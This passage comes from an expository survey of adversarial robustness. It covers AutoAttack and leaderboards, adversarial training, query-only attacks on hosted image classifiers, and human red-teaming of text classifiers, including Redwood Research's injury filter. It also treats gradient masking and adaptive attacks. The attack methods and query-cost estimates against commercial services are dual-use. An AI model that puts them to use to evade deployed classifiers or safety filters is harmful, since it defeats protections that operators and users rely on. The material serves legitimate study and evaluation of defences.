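| Worst result of all the above, image by image | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

A paper that used only the one-step attack would overstate this network's robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower than under the strongest single attack because some images that withstood 100 steps of PGD were misclassified under another attack.

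AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the second is Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

where *Z*₍₁₎ and *Z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is positive when the answer is wrong: in Liu and colleagues' example it is −0.36 for the failed attack and 0.13 for the successful one. The division makes the attack indifferent to scale. If a defender multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the labels stay the same, but the probabilities become almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy can vanish in rounding. The ratio does not change.

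The third component is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed against a network whose gradients are misleading. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it was much less effective against the networks under test.

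AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because one harmful change is enough to disprove robustness. Averaging the four results would inflate the classifier's score whenever one attack missed a harmful change that another found.

The evaluator runs the attacks in sequence, applying each one only to the images that survived the earlier ones. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench*, the field's main public leaderboard, with 50 CIFAR-10 images and just the two Auto-PGD attacks. The network labels 46 of the images correctly. The first attack succeeds on 19 of them, which leaves 27, and the second succeeds on one more. The score is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with 58% after a plain PGD attack. With all four attacks and the standard test set, the same network scores 59.53%. The standard error with 50 images is about 7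 points, so the higher figure does not mean that the longer test was weaker.

### What a single budget hides

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks at one L-infinity budget, 8/255, and one L2 budget, 0.5. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead measured accuracy across the whole range of budgets for 30 robust networks, using 1,000 images for each network and distance measure. They ran several minimum-change attacks on each image and kept the smallest change that caused a misclassification.

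Some of the curves of robust accuracy against budget cross. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network that Wang and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for a network that Maini and colleagues trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. At larger budgets, Maini and colleagues' network has the higher robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues also score each curve by the area under it, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that matches the best of the tested networks on each image. Maini and colleagues' network scores slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

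When Scionis and colleagues recalculated the AutoAttack rankings at ten L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Some of this movement probably means little, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images can be as high as 1.6 points, and at very small and very large budgets the networks' accuracies are so close that a slight difference can change the order. The crossing between Wang's and Maini's networks is better evidence that the ranking depends on the budget, because their accuracies differ by more than 11 points at the standard budget.

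The choice of distance matters even more than the budget, and it can change which of two networks is more robust. The network with the best whole-curve score for L-infinity, by Gowal and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its accuracy falls to 7.8% under an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. A network that Jiang and colleagues trained against L1 attacks has a robust accuracy of 51.7% under the same L1 budget but only 35.7% under the L-infinity one.

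The same experiments show that AutoAttack can overstate L2 robustness. On 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used in designing their combination, the new attacks gave L2 robust accuracies that were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's. For one ImageNet network, the figure fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. For L-infinity at 8/255, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average, so its figures there are harder to improve on than its L2 figures, at least with attacks of this kind.

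Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computing time. If a new network's curve after a quick attack already lies below an established network's curve after a slow one, the evaluator can reject the new network at once, because further attacks could only lower its curve. This is a sound prediction of the full test's result, but it doesn't prove that the established network is more robust, because that network's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it.

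### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses these attacks to choose the weights. If θ stands for the weights, ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by changing the images, and the defender solves the outer minimization by changing the weights. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It repeats the attack for every batch because a change that fooled the earlier weights may not fool the updated ones. With ten PGD steps, each update needs ten gradient calculations for the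 attack and one for the weights, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual.

PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the procedure guarantees nothing about changes it did not find. Networks can also overfit to the attacks, and keep improving on attacked training images while their accuracy on attacked test images falls. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) mentions stopping training early as a remedy, along with other refinements such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

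### Where the scores stand

In an old copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to November 2020, Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best network has 65.87%. In a later list by Croce and colleagues, with entries up to 2024, the best network is Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 (2024), with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Progress has slowed, from a gain of almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 networks to about 8 between 2020 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

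*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher record of 75.28% robust accuracy, with 93.6% clean accuracy, for a network by Amini and colleagues that uses a method called MeanSparse. Bunzel took these figures from the leaderboard, but Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same network, with the same clean accuracy, in second place at 73.10% robust accuracy. They do not explain the difference in the list. It is probably due to a stronger attack on MeanSparse, because Bunzel uses AutoAttack results, while Croce and colleagues aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, including with attacks designed for one particular defence. The safer figure for the best CIFAR-10 result is therefore 73.71%.

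This casts some doubt on Bunzel's best ImageNet result as well (62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy), because that network also uses MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, Bunzel gives a MeanSparse network 87.28%, but Croce and colleagues rank it second, behind a network with 84.97%. If stronger attacks have lowered MeanSparse's scores in both CIFAR-10 tests, they might do the same on ImageNet.

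Croce and colleagues restrict which defences they accept, to exclude those that only appear robust. A network must in general have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel supplied this missing comparison for 186 robust networks. The average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, depends on which ordinary network he used as the baseline:

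| Test | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Median ordinary network | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

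Using the best ordinary network from the same year or earlier hardly changes the first column of losses. That column is useful to someone choosing a classifier, who could deploy the best ordinary network. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and, in some cases, enormous extra training sets. The last column comes closest to isolating the effect, but it covers only 41 of the 98 networks in the first row and 10 of the 38 for CIFAR-100.

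Even for a single network design, the baseline for measuring lost accuracy is uncertain. For the WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses the 96.0% reported in the paper that introduced the design, while the ordinarily trained copy on the leaderboard scores 94.78%. Wang and colleagues' robust version from 2023 has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, so the loss is either 3.6 or 2.3 points, while robust accuracy rises from zero to 67.31%. Robust networks have often also been trained on extra images, real or generated, which would hide part of the loss.

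### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent, not a result of poor training. In an artificial problem of the kind they analyzed, each input has one strong clue, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and the opposite otherwise. It also has 3,072 weak clues, each equal to 0.054 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak clues is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.108 can make each weak clue favor the wrong class as much as it favored the right one, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

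No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this problem. To get above 95% clean accuracy, it has to follow the weak clues in at least some of the cases where they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can produce such a contradiction on almost any input. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The weak clues correspond to the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

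The argument applies to photographs only if they have the same structure as the artificial problem, and they probably differ in one respect. In the artificial problem, the only clue that withstands the attack is wrong for 5% of inputs, so even a perfect learner has to choose between accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under attack. People can usually name the object in a photograph both before and after a change of 8/255, so a classifier that recognized objects as well as people do would lose little accuracy. On this view, most of the loss comes from limited data and imperfect training. However, Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling near 90% on accuracy under attack, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class.

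In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues argue that training under the usual definition of robustness makes a network smoother than it should be, because the definition requires a constant output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true class probabilities vary.

The leaderboard results give some support to both sides. Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into ordinary errors and errors that appear only under attack, built a training method with an adjustable weight on the second kind. Their 2019 network has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Madry and colleagues' earlier network, which has the same basic design, has 87.14% and 44.04%, so Zhang and colleagues' network gained about 9 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2 of clean accuracy. Over a longer period, however, both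 figures have risen together, which could not happen if every gain in one required a fixed loss in the other. The best WideResNet-28-10 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without extra real images in 2021 had 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 2023 version was 5.1 points higher in clean accuracy and 6.6 points higher in robust accuracy.

Another approach combines two networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system by Bai and colleagues, blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary network, the smallest gap of any CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's L-infinity comparison. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many training images per class, every robust network is at least 6.9 points below an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

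## Attacks that only query the classifier, by program or by hand

Anyone who uses a classifier through a website or an app can attack it only by querying it. These attacks often succeed because the classifier's answers to well-chosen inputs reveal much of what the gradient would. How much each answer reveals depends on whether it includes a score for every class, a score for the top class only, or just a label.

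### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can change one input value slightly, query again and see how the scores change. *ZOO* (2017) estimates gradients value by value in this way, and reports results comparable to those of the full-access Carlini-Wagner attack. But the method needs many queries. At two queries per value, estimating the full gradient for a single step of the attack takes 301,056 queries for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

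Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once instead. They draw *n* random directions *u*ᵢ, query the classifier a short distance σ forwards and backwards along each, and add up the directions, weighted by how much the score differs:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(y\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

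PGD then uses this estimate in place of the gradient. The estimate is noisy if *n* is much smaller than the number of pixels, but PGD uses only the signs, and the attack can still work when many of them are wrong. In the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, an attacker who pushes 60% of the values the right way and 40% the wrong way still gets a fifth of the largest possible shift in the score, which is about 11 times the typical shift from random pushes.

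Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 78%. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.05, or about 13 colour levels, and had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. With all the class scores visible, it succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the attack with less information. If the classifier shows only the top class and its score, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class, so that the target's score is visible, and alternates between moving the picture towards the original photograph and raising that score. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. If the classifier shows only a label, the attacker instead uses the share of randomly noised copies of the image that still receive the target label. Each such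 measurement takes many queries. This version succeeded on 90% of the 100 images they tried, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as when the classifier shows all its scores.

### Square Attack

An attacker can also work without computing or estimating gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the query-only component of AutoAttack. The attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, moves each colour channel within the square to the upper or lower limit, and queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the next class has shrunk, and discards it otherwise.

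The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 photograph to 3 pixels wide after 8,000 queries. The shape matters because these networks begin with small filters that each process a patch of neighbouring pixels, and a square fills more of those patches than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with single-colour squares, but 401 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random with independent signs.

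Their main test counted any wrong class as a success and allowed a change of up to 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The average was 197 queries for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16, another ImageNet network. For VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the images. These figures can't be compared directly with the 11,550 above, because causing any wrong class is much easier than causing one particular class.

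Averages like these are hard to compare without the attacks' failure rates, because they cover only the images on which each attack succeeded and so favour attacks that fail on difficult images. In the L2 test on Inception v3, an attack called SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where these two and a third attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

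A query-only attack can find errors that a full-access attack misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes of up to 2.0 to attack a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes. Because the network's gradients were misleading, PGD with 100 random starts reduced measured robust accuracy only to 59.8%, while the query-only Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

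### Working from the label alone

An attacker who sees only the classifier's label learns very little from querying most images. If the classifier is confident that a photograph shows a cat, it will still answer "cat" after nearly any small random change, so the attacker cannot tell which changes helped. At the boundary between two classes, a tiny change can flip the answer, so each query gives one useful bit of information. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, even if it looks very different from the original, and move along the boundary towards the original.

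*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such attack to work on large photographs. It starts from random noise. At each step it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original photograph the same, then a small move towards the photograph, and it undoes any move that brings back the correct label. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label. If nearly all of them bring back the correct label, the moves are too large for the boundary to look flat.

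The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those from full-access attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while the Carlini-Wagner attack ran the network forwards 16,000 times and backwards 16,000 times to get gradients. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the image clearly looked like a cat to a person, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

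The Boundary Attack learns nothing from the moves it undoes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers too. They first find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a misclassified image and the original. Around the boundary point *x* they query *B* random directions *u*ᵦ at a small distance δ, record φ = 1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is correct, and average:

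$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

The attack averages the directions, counting those that lead to the wrong label positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary into the region of wrong answers. The attack takes a step that way, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then searches back towards the original for a closer boundary point. The first round uses 100 directions, and later rounds use more.

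The saving is large when queries are scarce. The table gives the median L-infinity change that each attack had reached after a given number of queries, converted to colour levels out of 255:

| Task (ResNet classifiers) | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| | HopSkipJump | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary | 67 | 60 | 8 |
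| | HopSkipJump | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| ImageNet, one particular class | Boundary | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| | HopSkipJump | 84 | 56 | 23 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same success rate.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions of change by testing both at the same distance. If only one of them fools the classifier, that direction is better. This avoids an exact search for the boundary along each direction, which takes about ten queries to locate it to within a thousandth of the interval.

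### Practising on a substitute

An attacker can also use queries to build a copy of the classifier, attack the copy with full access, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the original. This works when the examples transfer from the copy to the original. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues needed a separately collected set of files to train their copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues instead started from a handful of examples and generated the rest of the training inputs.

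To copy a digit classifier, for example, the attacker collects ten images of each digit, gets the target's labels for them and trains a substitute on those labels. The attacker then shifts a copy of each image in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, and gets the target's labels for these copies too. Each round doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Random noise did not work as training data, probably because it looks nothing like real inputs. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate, but its boundaries between classes must be close to the target's.

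Papernot and colleagues tried this on classifiers that three companies had trained and hosted for them. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The substitutes for the last two were logistic regressions, which are linear models. Once the substitute is trained, attacking another image takes no more queries, whereas Square Attack and HopSkipJump need new queries for each image.

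Adversarial examples made on a substitute model are less dependable than those found by searching directly on the target. Ilyas and colleagues note that transferred examples often fail, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Brendel and colleagues add that a defender can train against transferred examples, and that this defense worked against almost every attack in a 2017 competition.

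### What a query count measures

A query count measures how much searching an attack took, not how often the classifier errs. If an attacker tried random changes independently, the average number of tries would be the inverse of the share of changes that cause an error, so an average of 73 would mean that about 1 in 73 changes causes an error. But these attacks base each query on the answers to earlier ones, and a better search lowers the count without any change in the classifier. For example, one CIFAR-10 network withstood the Boundary Attack for 20,000 queries, but HopSkipJump fooled it in 1,000.

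The number of queries helps show which attackers can afford an attack. Ilyas and colleagues report that one image-classification service charges $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries. At $2.40, the median attack costs about $28 when all scores are visible and about $6,500 when only the label is. Chen and colleagues mention a limit of 1,800 requests per minute at Google's image service. At that rate, the two attacks would take about 6 minutes and 25 hours. Chen and colleagues also point out that a service could detect and block long runs of similar queries, which would prevent the attacks that need more queries. The number of queries needed in practice may also differ from laboratory figures. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that one of Ilyas and colleagues' attacks on the Google service took about 20,000 queries for a single image, with a change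 twice as large as in their ImageNet tests.

### People as the searchers

Automated search works well for small changes to an image, because a change of a few colour levels rarely alters what the image shows. But in text, a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a program that edits freely may change the correct label without detecting it. Researchers have therefore often relied on people to find errors in text classifiers.

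In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a passage and a second statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. They gave paid writers a passage and one of these three labels, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that the classifier would mislabel. The writers saw the classifier's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

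When a statement fooled the classifier, two other people labelled it, and a third broke ties. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger classifier, partly on the new examples, and had the writers attack that one. The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. The later targets were groups of models based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and each attempt was tested on one model picked at random from the group.

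| Round | Attempts that seemed to fool the classifier | Confirmed by other people | Average attempts per passage | Average minutes per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BERT) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 (RoBERTa) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 (stronger RoBERTa) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5.6 |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, so its Wikipedia row is the one comparable with the earlier rounds. The classifiers became harder to fool. Nie and colleagues write that the time per error also rose with each round, but in their figures it rose only between the first and the second.

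The RoBERTa model in round 2 misclassified about 9% of the examples in MNLI, a standard test collection that nobody wrote to fool it. That is slightly more than the 8.1% of deliberate attempts that produced a confirmed error, but it doesn't show that the writers were ineffective. The error rate per attempt is another measure of the effort needed to find an error, and it can't be compared with an error rate on ordinary inputs. The passages in the two collections differ, and a writer stopped after the first success but kept going after a failure, which added failures to the record. The confirmation step also threw out about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds, while no such step reduced the MNLI figure.

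Unlike a changed pixel, hand-written examples that a classifier gets wrong can show what kind of reasoning it fails at. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) manually sorted the development examples from all three rounds by the type of inference needed, so that developers could compare a classifier's accuracy on each type.

*Dynabench* (2021) turns the procedure into an open web platform of the same name, where people write examples meant to fool current models on several language tasks, over repeated rounds. It argues that models now reach human-level scores on new fixed tests within a few years, and that these scores overstate how well they handle language. If people keep writing new examples against the latest models, the test cannot become outdated in the same way.

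### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had people search for mistakes by a classifier that already made very few serious ones. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a program that continues short stories and a classifier to filter out any continuation in which a character is injured. They treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure and the rejection of a harmless sentence as a minor problem.

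They could therefore set the filter strictly enough to reject any continuation that the classifier scored above about 0.2% for injury. People who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones found them about equally good, because the program could write another continuation when one was rejected.

On 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the first classifier missed 2 injuries (0.08%) and rejected 25.5% of the harmless examples. Its clean accuracy, as usually counted, was therefore only about 75%, a figure that does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

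Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would miss. In the first round, they wrote examples by hand and checked the classifier's score. Next, a language model paraphrased their successful examples. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The highlighting used the classifier's gradient, so these contractors had more than query access. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on data that included the failures, keeping the total number of training examples the same.

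| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, while the ordinary miss rate did not change. That rate was already too low to show an improvement, since with only two misses the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01% and 0.3%. Neither measure can replace the other, because 26 minutes of deliberate work by a contractor can't be converted into a number of missed injuries per million stories.

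The time also depends on who is searching. Against the later classifiers, the contractors tended to produce borderline cases, with implied or indirect injuries. Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool and found cases that were more blatant, partly because they searched differently. A more skilled attacker might therefore need less time than a contractor's 26 minutes.

Examples written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, so the training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do much better. They thought it would still fail in some cases, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

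### Test sets made from one model's errors

A classifier's score on a test set of collected failures depends on which classifier's failures were collected. Suppose that classifiers A and B each get 500 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, and that 300 of these inputs are the same for both. On a test set made of A's 500 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although both are 95% accurate on the original inputs. On a test set made of B's errors, the scores are reversed.

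In general, if the test set contains all of A's errors,

$$\text{accuracy of B on A's errors}=1-P(\text{B errs}\mid\text{A errs}).$$

The score thus measures how much the two classifiers' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, B would make only 5% of A's errors and score 95%. Even a less accurate classifier can score higher. One with 90% accuracy that makes 1,000 errors and shares 200 of them with A would score 60%.

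The best-known image test set of this kind is ImageNet-A. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), it has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), the set's makers downloaded many photographs for each class, then removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and those for which its confidence in the correct class was above 15%. This selection makes ResNet-50's accuracy on the set close to zero, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy on photographs in general.

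Scores from networks that played no part in selecting the photographs are more informative. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the photographs fool these networks too, so the set exposes weaknesses that many networks share. Because nobody altered the photographs, these errors can also occur without an attacker. The set can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because its makers discarded the photographs that the selecting network classified correctly.

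Nie and colleagues' results show how far the choice of target can distort a ranking. Each column on the right gives accuracy on test examples that had fooled that round's target, and guessing would score about 33%:

| Classifier | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, target in round 1 | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, same training data | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
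| RoBERTa, target in round 2 | 90.9% | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, target in round 3 | 91.0% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI and on the errors collected from BERT. But on the round 3 examples, which the writers aimed at RoBERTa, BERT scores higher than every RoBERTa model in the table. Leaving the target out of the ranking would not fix this. The RoBERTa model trained on the same data as BERT was never a target, and it still scores about 7 points lower than BERT. Models from one family share many errors, so a test set built against one of them puts the others at a disadvantage too. A fairer test set would collect errors from several model families.

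Nie and colleagues interpret the low scores in rounds 2 and 3 more favourably. The writers faced a different model from the group at each attempt, and the models still scored well below chance on the finished sets, so the writers must have found weaknesses common to the whole group. This is a good reply to the objection that such a set only reflects the quirks of one set of weights. But comparisons between model families are still unfair, because the models in each group had the same design and differed mainly in their random starting points.

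Selecting inputs that a classifier seems to get wrong also selects inputs with wrong labels. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are mislabelled and that a classifier is truly 95% accurate. It will seem to err on about 595 inputs, of which about 100, or 17%, will be mislabelled. The remedy is to have other people check every example, as Nie and colleagues did. Their checkers confirmed only 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about 49% in each of the later rounds.

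Another objection is that a fixed set of failures goes out of date as models change. Dynabench collects new failures in every round to avoid this, but it loses the main advantage of a fixed test, the ability to compare scores from different years. When the examples and the target classifier both change, a lower score in a later round may be due to a weaker classifier or better writers. Researchers can partly separate the two by running old and new classifiers on every round's examples, as Nie and colleagues did, and by also keeping an ordinary random test set.

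## How far a robust-accuracy figure can be trusted

An attack can show that an image is not robust, and a proof can show that it is. For a given classifier, distance and budget, this puts three figures in a fixed order:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any actual attack}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that are proved to keep their label under any change within the budget. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong without an attack, an attack flips another 250, and proofs cover 500 of the rest. True robust accuracy is between 50% and 65%, because the remaining 150 images have been neither flipped nor proved robust. Scores on robustness leaderboards are upper bounds, like the 65% here, so a weak attack makes a classifier look better.

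### Gradients that lead an attack astray

A defence can get a high score by disrupting the attack's search without removing any errors. Suppose a developer rounds a network's output scores to very fine steps. The labels hardly change, but a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded scores unchanged. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that it can make gradient-based attacks fail without shrinking the set of harmful changes.

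In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked whether nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on misleading gradients. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted attackers with full access, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and the seventh on 45% of images.

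Attackers use different methods against defences that disrupt the gradient, depending on the cause. Some defences process the image in a way that has no usable derivative. The attacker can then run the real processing step forwards but calculate the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it. Other defences add randomness, so a single gradient mostly reflects one random draw, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Defences that pass the image through a long chain of computations can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large, which the attacker avoids by rewriting the search in terms of other variables.

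Thermometer encoding belongs to the first kind. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising past the marks on a scale. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros, so small changes usually have no effect on the encoded image. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden step from zero to one with a ramp when they calculated gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, compared with the 47% they give for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

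The two defences whose claimed robust accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not lower both used adversarial training. One was Madry and colleagues' network, whose score AutoAttack later reduced only to 44%.

### From 50% to 0.16%

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random or by how easy the defences were to break.

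One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer (the top 10% in the strongest version) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, and the network's scores jump. Its designers argued that this would defeat any attack that follows gradients. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the defense combined with adversarial training.

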